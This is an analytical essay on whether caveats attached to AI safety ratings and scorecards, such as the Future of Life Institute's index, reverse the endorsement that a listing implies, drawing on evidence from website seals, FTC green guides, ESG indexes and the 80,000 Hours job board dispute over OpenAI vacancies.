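# Do caveats on AI safety ratings undo the endorsement a listing implies?

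## What AI safety ratings are and how they can imply endorsement

An AI safety rating is a published judgement of how safely a company develops artificial intelligence or how safe one of its models is. Nonprofits, testing firms and government institutes publish them. Many raters attach a caveat, a statement that limits what readers should conclude from the rating. For example, on the first anniversary of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

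Readers who see a company's name on a safety list may think better of the company, and a caveat like that may or may not reverse this effect.

### Scorecards, leaderboards and evaluation reports

A scorecard grades several developers on set criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents one produced for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. It scores twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks, against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores rate written commitments, and the paper lists as a limitation that these may not reflect what companies do.

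A leaderboard ranks models by test results, and its publisher updates it as new models appear. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched one on December 1, 2026 with the article *Toward a safer future* (2026). The leaderboard's score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, with extra weight on the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The firm calls the score the Safety Index, a broad name for a test of refusals, but it states openly that the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now.

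FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 per model.

An evaluation report is an outside tester's written findings on one model or one developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written several, including *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The verdicts in such reports can be hard to summarise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's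 report inadequate to show it, so it endorsed the conclusion but clearly not the report.

Some publishers combine these forms. By early December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security firm, had 17 benchmarks, each comparing models, and 78 reports on individual models.

### Who acts on the ratings

Buyers are the most obvious audience for AI safety ratings. Artificial Analysis says it wants to help users and decision-makers choose models. Companies that build someone else's model into their own products may inherit some of the risk, and Stelling and colleagues list them as readers of a scorecard. They also list investors assessing their exposure, regulators checking whether a framework meets legal requirements, and campaigners. Job-seekers are a less direct audience. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation,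 particularly when their reputation affects hiring, which presumes that some applicants care how a laboratory scores.

Officials had new reasons to take an interest in AI safety ratings by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House task force had given the developers of the most capable models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would go further by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and giving the government power to block dangerous ones.

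Most other people who hear about a rating will hear about it from reporters. Gray Swan gives reporters press kits containing charts, data and logo files. The business outlet Raconteur has passed on both results and a warning that safety institutes in different countries use different tests, and that firms adopting AI should not assume even a trusted supplier's models are safe.

The raters hope to reach, or might reach, all of these people. It is harder to know how much a rating influences any of them.

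### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute published this edition, its fourth, in July 2026. It is a useful example because it has most of the features that make the problem difficult.

The institute chose the nine companies in the index based on their standings on Arena, a leaderboard of model performance, their continued investment in frontier systems, and regional spread, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek kept its place for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. Because safety was not a criterion, only a company's grades, and not its inclusion in the index, could reflect well on its safety.

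The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then reviewed the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in each domain. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each could decide how to weigh the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores into an overall score on the American 4.3-point scale.

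The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so they did not have to give any company an A, and no company got one in any domain. The highest domain grade was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. The table shows the overall results and the grades for existential safety, which covers how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. It also gives the scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

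| Company | Overall grade | Score, Summer 2026 | Score, Winter 2025 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F |
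| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

The report's text doesn't match its table in two places. The text gives OpenAI a C+, and it lists C- as the highest grade for existential safety, while the highest in the table is D+. The table is probably right in both cases. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the D+ also appears in the report's separate results for existential safety.

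### What the index's caveats cover, and where they are

The institute sets out its limitations in section 3.6 of the full report, and they are serious. Companies control what they disclose, so reviewers find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. They cannot assess some important practices at all, such as how much a company spends to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. The institute cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

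Relying on benchmarks and documented incidents in the current-harms domain "likely understates the true scope of harm". Focusing on observable practices may undervalue things like safety culture. The reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and letting them decide the weighting makes the results somewhat less consistent.

Some of these caveats suggest that the grades are too generous, because companies may overstate what they do and benchmarks may miss real harm. Another suggests that a company's grade may be too harsh, because it may have good practices that it keeps private. A reader who absorbed the whole section would trust the numbers less but not know whether to adjust them up or down. The caveats are all about measurement, and the section includes no warning that a high place is not approval.

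The institute comes closest to such a warning in two remarks elsewhere. In the results, it writes that even the strongest performers "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations". Three pages later, it relays a reviewer's complaint about companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

The placement of caveats also matters. In the full report, the scorecard is on page 2 and the limitations are on page 14, after the executive summary. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index has the scorecard, key findings and method, but no limitations section, only a note that the evidence stops at June 3. The institute's two-page summary, the version a busy official is most likely to print, has the full table of grades but no limitations section either. By contrast, METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol opened with a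 note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post (METR, 2026).

The institute displays its harshest findings prominently. "Inadequate safety is a global problem" appears on the same page as the scorecard in both the full report and the summary. A reader who continues past the table will find plenty of criticism, but has to go to page 14 for the reasons to doubt the grades themselves.

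### Three things a reader may infer

Implied endorsement is approval that readers infer from a rating although the rater never stated it. Someone who sees Anthropic at the top of the table might conclude that Anthropic is safe, that it is safer than its rivals, or that the Future of Life Institute approves of it. Readers can easily confuse these conclusions, but the index supports some much more strongly than others.

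The institute comes close to denying that Anthropic is safe. The company received a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, an area where the reviewers judged that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy".

The scores support ranking Anthropic above its rivals, at least for the practices the reviewers could see. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and finishes 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI. The order means less further down, where 0.01 points separate Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud, which is surely too little to choose a supplier on.

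The institute does not state approval of any company. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" and for weakening its commitment to pause development. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed calls to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and a reader who sees it is unlikely to think the institute admires the industry. The institute does credit particular practices, such as Anthropic's publication of its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, but that falls well short of approving of the company.

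A caveat can correct one of these beliefs without changing the others. If the institute printed "inclusion is not endorsement" under the table, a reader could accept that and still think Anthropic safe because experts had ranked it first. Krishan (2026) made this inference from rank to safety in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, which opened with "The safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts" but was otherwise critical of the company.

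If an index's best grade is a C+, people who see that grade and consider it poor may well not need a warning about endorsement, but people who hear only who came first still do.

### Measuring what a caveat does

To find out whether a caveat works, a researcher needs readers' average opinion of a developer in three conditions: when the rating leaves the developer out, when it lists the developer without a caveat, and when it lists the developer with one. The *listing effect* is how much opinion rises when the developer appears without a caveat, compared with not appearing. The *caveat effect* is how much opinion then changes when the rater adds the caveat. Dividing the fall by the rise gives the *share undone*:

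share undone = (listed without caveat − listed with caveat) / (listed without caveat − not listed)

In a hypothetical example, readers score a developer 50 out of 100 when it is not listed, 60 when it is listed, and 57 when the listing has a caveat. The listing effect is a rise of 10 points, the caveat effect is a fall of 3, and the share undone is 0.3. A share of 0 means the caveat had no effect, and a share of 1 means it returned opinion to its unlisted level. If the caveat lowered the score to 47, the share would be 1.3, and the developer would have been better off unlisted. If the caveat made the rater seem more honest and raised the score to 62, the share would be −0.2.

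The result depends on which belief the researcher asks about. The same caveat might undo nearly all of the belief that the rater approves of a developer and almost none of the belief that the developer is safe. A value of 1, meaning the caveat undoes the belief completely, is not always the right target. If the rater does not approve of a developer, a caveat should ideally remove any belief that it does. But readers learn from the index that Anthropic outscored Mistral by more than two points, and a caveat that erased that information would defeat part of the rating's purpose.

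The share is also unreliable when the listing effect is small. If a listing raises opinion by 1 point and the caveat lowers it by 1 point, the share is 1. But if the unlisted figure is half a point too high or too low, the true share would be 0.67 or 2, respectively.

When a listing lowers opinion, as an F may, the share of the endorsement that a caveat undoes has no meaning. Suppose readers give a company 50 when it is not listed and 35 when they see its F. A caveat that lifts opinion to 41 produces a share of 0.4, as if it had undone two-fifths of an endorsement, but there was no endorsement and the caveat made the company look better. Researchers should then report the listing effect and the caveat effect separately, in points. For xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the risk is that a caveat about how little outsiders can verify softens a warning the institute meant to give.

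## Working out what a listing says before any caveat is added

A caveat can only undo an endorsement that readers have already inferred, so a rater first needs to know what readers could reasonably infer from the list alone. That depends on how they think the rater chose the entries. Someone reading a guide to ten restaurants in a large city assumes that the editors tried many more and preferred these, but nobody assumes that about restaurants in a phone book. An AI safety rating of nine companies could be either kind of list, and a reader who sees only the table has to guess which. Many will probably guess that the rater selected the companies, because most short published lists are selective.

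### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a reader is considering 200 AI developers, half of which are sound, meaning that they meet the reader's safety standard. The reader can't tell which is which, so each has a 50% chance of being sound. A rater with better information then publishes a hand-picked list that includes 60% of the sound developers and 20% of the unsound ones. Of the developers on the list, the rater attaches a caveat to 30% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. The table shows what follows from these invented numbers.

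| Group | Sound | Unsound | Chance that a developer in the group is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Not on the list | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| On the list | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| On the list, with a caveat | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| On the list, without a caveat | 42 | 8 | 84% |

Being listed raises a developer from 50% to 75%. A caveat lowers that to 60%, still above the original 50%, even though the rater chose fairly well which developers to caveat. Listed developers without a caveat rise to 84%, because the rater could have warned about them and didn't.

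The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Sound developers are three times as likely as unsound ones to be listed, so a listing triples the odds that a developer is sound, from 1:1 to 3:1. Listed sound developers are half as likely as listed unsound ones to get a caveat, so a caveat halves the odds to 1.5:1, a 60% chance that the developer is sound. To return the odds to 1:1, the rater would have to attach the caveat to listed unsound developers three times as often as to listed sound ones, for example to 75% of the unsound and 25% of the sound.

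Many caveats don't distinguish between listed developers, because the rater prints the same sentence under every entry. In the example, a caveat on all 80 listed developers would leave each of them at 75%. A general statement such as "inclusion is not endorsement" can still weaken the implied endorsement, but only by changing what readers believe about how the rater made the list. If readers learn that the rater ignored safety when choosing developers, they have no reason to move from 50% to 75%.

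Now suppose that all 200 developers are large and the rater lists every large developer. Readers then learn nothing about soundness from the listing alone, and the chance that a listed developer is sound stays at 50%. At the same rates as before, 30 sound and 60 unsound developers would get a caveat, so a developer with one would have a 33% chance of being sound. A listing with this caveat therefore puts a developer's chance above the original 50% if the list is hand-picked, but below it if the list is complete.

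The example also shows that the share undone depends on what readers know about the list. A reader who has never heard of it starts at 50% and rises to 75% when a developer is listed. A caveat undoes 15 points of that 25-point rise, a share of 0.6. A better informed reader puts a developer missing from the list at 33% and, knowing that the rater sometimes adds caveats, puts one listed without a caveat at 84%. A caveat undoes 24 points of that 51-point rise, a share of 0.47. Researchers who report a share undone should therefore also report what their readers knew about the list.

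Few readers would do this calculation, and none would know the rates. The model shows what a reader would be justified in concluding from a listing. It takes evidence to establish what people actually conclude and whether raters select as well as readers suppose, and most of that evidence comes from outside AI.

### Seals on websites

A listing is evidence that a developer is sound only if sound developers are more likely than unsound ones to be listed. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the same condition for the certification marks that websites display to reassure visitors, and checked whether two of them met it. The owner of a certification mark licenses it to firms that meet the owner's standard.

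Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, used the firm's data to assess about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 94.6% counted as trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of the sites without one.

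TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this and saw the seal should have more than halved the odds they gave to the site being trustworthy, though it would still very probably have been trustworthy. The result held when Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

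TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. The Better Business Bureau's rival seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory record on complaints. Of its 287 sites, 284 passed. Edelman counts this as a modest success for stricter selection, but the evidence is weak because the difference isn't statistically significant and the estimate turns negative among sites with forms or downloads. Stricter selection was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

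TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's study, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without answering Edelman, because a certifier can reject or improve many applicants and still certify a group that is worse than the sites that never applied. A better objection is that TRUSTe had no rules on how much email a site could send or what software it could bundle. Edelman accepts this but argues that users treat the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Users' beliefs are the right thing to test for implied endorsement.

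TRUSTe also had a caveat in its terms and conditions, which prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Meanwhile, eBay showed the seal on its main registration page, and TRUSTe advertised a customer's claim that the seal had increased registrations.

Edelman suggests that a seal like this survives because people learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable, and their reputation carried over to later ones. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, against 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006. These counts seem to include less popular sites, which would explain why 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% failure rate above. Edelman had to judge old members by their recent behaviour, so the trend is approximate. An AI rater that starts with a few careful choices and then expands could repeat this decline without anyone noticing for years.

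### What people read into a seal

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects people to read environmental seals as broadly as Edelman thought they read TRUSTe's. Its Green Guides advise marketers on environmental claims. According to their section *Certifications and seals of approval*, a seal that doesn't make its basis clear, through its name or otherwise, likely conveys that the product is good for the environment in general. Marketers can hardly ever prove that, so the FTC tells them not to use such a seal unless clear and prominent wording limits it to specific benefits.

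The FTC's *Green Certification Examples* contrast a seal that has only the words "Green", "Approved" and the name of an institute with one that adds "Biodegradable", "Recyclable" and "Compostable". The Guides work through several harder cases, and a few of them resemble AI ratings closely:

- A lighting manufacturer displays the seal of an association to which it belongs. Buyers will likely think the association tested the lights, so the manufacturer should add that "it has not evaluated this product".
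- A certifier called EarthSmart checks only chemical emissions during use. The seal should read "EarthSmart Certified for reduced chemical emissions during product usage", or have similar wording beside it.
- A certifier evaluates a window cleaner on 35 attributes and awards a seal with the text "Environment Approved". The seal is still likely deceptive without a qualification, because 35 attributes don't add up to approval of everything. The suggested wording tells buyers that virtually all products affect the environment and sends them to a web page for the attributes.

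The last case is the nearest to a scorecard with 37 indicators. The EarthSmart case fits Artificial Analysis's refusal test, the Safety Index.

Some of the evidence behind the rule concerns words rather than seals. The FTC asked consumers about an unqualified "green" claim, and more than half of them read further claims into it, The Tan Sheet reported in *FTC Advises Against Unqualified "Green" Claims, Including Eco-Seals*. A bare seal plausibly works the same way, but that result doesn't prove it. The FTC has still acted on the rule. Its staff sent warning letters in September 2015 to five providers of seals and 32 businesses that displayed them, according to *“Green” Certifications and Seals Do Not Have FTC Approval* (2015).

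The Green Guides cover marketers who make environmental claims. They don't apply to a nonprofit that grades AI companies, though a rater can borrow their reasoning.

### Experiments with seals on AI systems

Researchers have also tested seals on AI systems directly, with mixed results. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments comparing participants who saw an AI system with a certification label to participants who saw it without one. The label raised trust in the system and the intention to use it. The first experiment had 128 participants recruited through social media and direct messages, about two-thirds of whom lived in Germany, so its results are weak evidence about people in general.

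Two later findings matter more for raters. People who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less, and the same inference puts the unlisted developers in the worked example at 33%. Experiments on unlabelled news items test the reverse case, in which the label is a warning. A label that spelled out the principles behind it also raised trust more than a bare label did. The FTC recommends stating the basis of a seal to narrow what people infer, but here the extra detail seems to have strengthened the endorsement. The principles were all reassuring, though, and a label that also named what the certifier had not checked might have had a different effect.

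Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes other null results, including one in which participants may not have known what the label meant. It also describes a proposal that a label adds nothing once a system already looks trustworthy enough.

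Scharowski and colleagues (2023) were more positive in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, concluding from interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively. But much of this evidence is about people's attitudes to labels, and people may welcome a label without it changing their minds about a product.

These results can be reconciled, because a seal should only influence a reader who believes that the issuer can tell sound systems from unsound ones. An unfamiliar seal in an experiment gives people little reason to believe that, while a panel of well-known professors gives them more. A respected AI rater should therefore expect its listings to have a larger effect than an obscure rater's, and it needs a caveat more.

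### Companies joining and leaving sustainability indexes

Investors lose money if they misread a list, so their behaviour is a useful check on what people say in surveys. Financial firms publish sustainability indexes, lists of companies they judge to do well on environmental, social and governance matters. They add and remove companies on set dates, so researchers can calculate a company's abnormal return, which is how far its share price moves beyond what would be expected from the wider market.

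Barontini and Gioja (2025), in *The market power of ESG index providers*, examined 4,605 additions to and removals from 11 MSCI indexes between 2011 and 2021. These indexes are selective, since most aim for the best-scoring half or quarter of companies in each sector. Added companies gained 0.54% and removed companies lost 0.66% between the announcement and 30 trading days after the change took effect. The gain was too small to distinguish from zero and the loss only just passed a weak statistical test, but the gap of 1.2 percentage points between them was clear.

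Some of that movement doesn't reflect anyone's opinion, because funds that track an index have to buy the companies that join and sell the ones that leave. On the day the changes took effect, trading rose by 68% for added companies and 182% for removed ones. Barontini and Gioja argue that price differences lasting 30 days reflect information as well as forced trading. That is reasonable, but the two effects are hard to separate cleanly.

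They also expected investors to react more strongly to MSCI's stricter indexes, as the selection model predicts, but mostly found no stronger reaction. For removals, this may be because a company that leaves a strict index can stay on a looser one. For additions, even professionals seem to pay limited attention to how selective a list is.

Of 43 earlier studies that Barontini and Gioja sorted, about 42% at least partly supported the idea that investors reward additions and punish removals, 37% were mixed and 21% found little or no support. Several found that removals mattered more than additions. *Is there a Gold Social Seal?* (Kappou and Oikonomou, 2012) examined about 570 additions to two American indexes, the KLD 400 and the Calvert index, and about 250 removals. Joining either index made no material difference to a company's share price. Companies had an abnormal loss of 14% over the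 six months after leaving the KLD 400, compared with 1.4% after leaving the Calvert index. The removed companies' operating performance also got worse, so the 14% loss may have more to do with their business than with the list.

A fair test needs companies of similar quality on and off the list. *Do investors actually value sustainability?* (Hawn, Chatterji and Mitchell, 2018) compared members of the Dow Jones Sustainability World Index with similar companies outside it, over 17 years and 27 countries, and found that investors cared little about the announcements. *Do investors actually value sustainability indices?* (Durand, Paugam and Stolowy, 2019) repeated the study with a tighter comparison. The researchers told the Global Network for Advanced Management (2020) that their control group was companies with similar ratings from another agency that were not on the index.

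Durand and colleagues also found no effect on share prices. But more financial analysts followed a company after it joined the index, and companies that stayed on it gained long-term investors. Being listed therefore brought attention, and possibly some goodwill over time.

This is the best evidence on listing by itself, and it suggests a small effect on experts. Investors already have other ratings and company accounts, so one more list adds little. A job-seeker who knows only one AI rating has much less other information, so the listing effect could be much larger.

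### How AI raters choose whom to list

Website seals, AI labels and sustainability indexes all go to companies or products that met some standard. No study described here tested a scorecard that gives some of the listed companies an F. The evidence therefore applies best to lists without grades, and to readers who know that a developer is listed but don't know its grade.

The Future of Life Institute didn't select companies for safety in its index, which is close to a complete list of the most capable developers. But the page with the scorecard doesn't explain how the institute chose them. The selection rule is on page 11, and the executive summary refers to "nine leading AI companies", which someone could take to mean leading in safety. A newcomer will probably think the list is more hand-picked than it is, unless they see the three Fs in the table.

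Other ratings cover only some companies because of what they rate. A scorecard of safety frameworks, such as SaferAI's, can only include companies that have published one. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not, so even the lowest-scoring company on such a scorecard has taken a step that these three haven't. Being listed is therefore some evidence in a developer's favour, though weak.

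Leaderboards that test every model the rater can access come closest to listing everything, although they miss models that developers keep to themselves. At the other extreme, staff at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours choose which vacancies to show on its job board, so readers are right to treat a listing there as a deliberate choice. A company may also be missing from an old list only because it became important after the last update, which for AI Lab Watch, a scorecard created by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, was in September 2025.

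Evaluation reports usually need the developer's cooperation. METR could not have assessed Anthropic's internal research without access to internal data. In such cases the developer partly decides whether it gets evaluated, and it isn't obvious which kind of developer volunteers. Those with sound practices may volunteer because they have less to hide, or those with unsound practices may volunteer because they need the credit more, as with TRUSTe.

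In the Future of Life Institute's index, the five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places, with an average score of 1.83. The four that didn't answer averaged 0.58. This is slight evidence for the opposite of the TRUSTe result, but it is partly circular, because the reviewers had more evidence on companies that replied and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. The two groups also nearly overlap, since Z.ai barely beat Alibaba Cloud. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not this one, and its score fell sharply. The index doesn't show how much of that fall came from the missing answers.

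Removals need particular care if readers of AI safety ratings resemble investors at all. DeepSeek only just kept its place in this edition. If it is dropped from the next one for capability reasons, some readers will assume that it failed on safety. If a less familiar company replaces it, they may give that company credit that nobody intended. A sentence beside the table about who left and why would address both misreadings.

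### Questions for judging a listing effect

A rater can estimate much of its own listing effect before running any experiment, by answering these questions:

- Which developers did the rater consider and leave out, and was safety the reason for any of them? If it wasn't, the listing itself is no evidence of safety, and the rater should say so where readers will see it.
- Roughly what share of the developers it thinks sound are on the list, and what share of those it thinks unsound? Dividing the first by the second gives the number by which a well-informed reader should multiply the odds. A result near 1 means the listing alone tells readers almost nothing, and 3 is the figure in the worked example.
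- Can a developer get onto the list by applying, paying or cooperating, or stay off it by refusing? If so, the rater should compare those that took part with those that didn't, using a measure that doesn't depend on taking part. This is what Edelman did with the websites. The institute's survey now asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator, which would help with a check of this kind.
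- What would someone assume who saw only the rating's name and the list of companies? A broad word like "safety" invites a broad conclusion, and readers can't correct it with a selection rule they never see. A rater without legal control over the use of its name should expect many people to meet the rating in this form.
- How much do the intended readers already know? Regulators with their own test results will probably move less than applicants choosing between two job offers.
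- Does the caveat apply to every developer or only to some? If only to some, the rater should be ready to defend the higher opinion that readers will form of the others.

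## Deciding whether to list a developer or leave it out

A rater can leave out a developer if it expects a listing to make that developer look better than it should. The clearest public argument in AI safety about whether to do this is over the 80,000 Hours job board, which lists vacancies, including some at OpenAI, for people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. Since 2023, critics have asked 80,000 Hours to remove the OpenAI vacancies or at least warn applicants. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) prompted the fullest exchange. It took place on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

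A job board is in one respect a harder case than a scorecard, which can include a company and give it an F. A job board can only list a vacancy or leave it out, so any doubts about a listed employer have to go into a caveat.

### The first complaints

In May 2023 a forum user named Remmelt emailed 80,000 Hours to object to its listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and published the email nine months later in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Remmelt thought some of the jobs looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work, and complained that applicants weren't warned about how the companies had behaved.

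In a later comment on Raemon's post, Remmelt wrote that staff responded by removing one vacancy, defended the rest by pointing to articles on their website, and eventually stopped replying. After the public complaint in February 2024, they removed one more. They also found that a database change a few weeks earlier had accidentally removed the links from these vacancies to an article on working at AI companies. Those links were the board's main caveat, and staff hadn't noticed until then that they were missing.

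Another early complaint was that readers misunderstood the whole board. Some jobs are there mainly because they build skills and contacts for later work. In a Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% said they hadn't known this and thought it important. The critic who ran the poll considered the problem mostly solved by September 2023, after changes to the board, but wrote in August 2026 that the board was misleading again. The voters were self-selected, and the question was about types of job rather than approval of companies, but nobody in the later argument had a better count of what readers believed.

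### The request to remove OpenAI

On July 3, 2024, Raemon posted four main charges against OpenAI. It had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, provided far less, and then disbanded the team. It had used agreements that stopped people from criticising it. Helen Toner, a former board member, had described its chief executive, Sam Altman, misleading the board. Several people who had left OpenAI thought its safety culture was inadequate.

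Raemon asked for OpenAI's vacancies to be removed, arguing that anyone who could do good there would need unusual skill and a lot of knowledge about the company, and that a job board doesn't select for either. Raemon didn't claim that nobody should work at OpenAI, and had no objection to long articles that weigh up such a career. Raemon also considered leaving the vacancies up with a disclaimer explaining why people should be sceptical, and rejected that for OpenAI but guessed that it made sense for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

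Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and no longer trusted it to put safety first, but wrote that "we don't conceptualize the board as endorsing organisations". The board had already cut its OpenAI vacancies to information security and direct safety work after the bad news of the previous month. The argument for listing the security jobs was that even a reckless company wants to stop rivals from stealing its models, and the world is better off if nobody steals them.

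Raemon chose not to contest the security jobs and focused on the safety ones. Raemon argued that OpenAI could call an ordinary engineering job "alignment" (making AI systems do what people intend) and an outsider would struggle to tell, and put a 60% chance on one current vacancy being mostly about making models more capable. Barnes replied that the board already skipped some jobs that only sounded like safety work. Barnes added that it would count against listing a team if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or rewrote its goals to focus less on safety.

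This exchange made more progress than most of the thread because it replaced a question about OpenAI's character with one that evidence could settle. An AI rater that is unsure whether to keep a developer listed could do the same by writing down in advance what would make it drop the developer.

### Four versions of the caveat

The original caveat was weak. Peter Barnett, another commenter, quoted it and thought that if "news stories" referred to the departure of so many safety staff, the caveat gave far too positive an impression. Barnes accepted that it needed work and rewrote it twice in five weeks. By 2026, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* page had a much blunter version.

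| Date | What 80,000 Hours told readers about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | A "leading" company, "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work", with a link to an article on "considerations" |
| July 5, 2024 | We "recommend" specific positions, but not necessarily other jobs there |
| August 8, 2024 | A "frontier" company where we "post" specific opportunities; the article now covers "concerns about doing harm", and there are also concerns about its HR practices |
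| 2026 | We have concerns about its record on safety and "do not recommend almost any roles" there |

Barnes kept the August version short so that people would not skip it, and said the thread had helped improve it. Raemon agreed that it was better. But in late July another commenter, Linda Linsefors, had looked for the disclaimer and couldn't find it, and she said most people would only skim the page.

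### Whether any caveat could work

Elizabeth made the most radical objection. She argued that keeping the job on the board implied that 80,000 Hours approved of it, and that no amount of disclaimers could remove that implication. Disclaimers might even strengthen it, she argued, asking "why else would you host such a dangerous position?"

This is plausible, but it applies to one belief more than another. A reader who sees a stern warning about OpenAI will probably stop thinking that 80,000 Hours admires the company. The same reader may decide that the job must be extraordinary to be listed despite such doubts. The warning could then undo nearly all of the first belief and strengthen the second. A rater can reduce this effect with a fixed rule for inclusion, such as covering every developer above a certain size. Readers who know the rule don't have to invent a reason why a bad developer is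 listed.

Elizabeth also argued that anyone able to do good safety work at OpenAI would surely know it was hiring, because the company is so famous. In her view, the listing could therefore influence only people who were undecided, by giving them 80,000 Hours' approval. Jeff Kaufman, who mostly defended the board, agreed that there isn't much value in listing the jobs if the right people already know about them, but wrote that there isn't much harm either.

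Kaufman's other defence was that the board endorses jobs, not employers, and that a harmful company can have a very useful job. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied, in effect, that readers would not make this distinction. 80,000 Hours is known for promoting careers that do good, and it does approve of many of the employers on its board, so readers who take a listing as approval of the employer are usually right. Another commenter, calebp, pointed out that approval of the few recommended jobs at OpenAI also extends to all the other jobs there.

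Cotton-Barratt and Kaufman disagreed about the policy, but nearly the same evidence would have changed their minds. Cotton-Barratt would have moved towards the existing approach if fewer than 10% of visitors thought 80,000 Hours was more or less endorsing the employers. Kaufman would have moved away from it if many visitors were newcomers who ignored disclaimers. Neither had a survey of visitors, though one of a few hundred people could have largely settled the question.

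### Two lists instead of one

Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the job board into two sections. One would list only jobs at organisations 80,000 Hours was willing to endorse, with a note that absence from it was not a criticism. The other, possibly under a different name, would list every job that might do a lot of good, at any employer. If 80,000 Hours wanted only the broad list, Cotton-Barratt recommended moving that list off the 80,000 Hours website. Cotton-Barratt also suggested grades such as "Partially endorsed org".

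Kaufman's version, meant for use if many readers did turn out to be inexperienced, divided the jobs by how much thought they needed. Visitors would see the straightforwardly good jobs first and have to click to see those that were good only for the right person. He jokingly admitted to some bias in placing his own project's openings in the first group. The bias points to a real problem, because every organisation will want to be in the top section and somebody has to turn most of them down.

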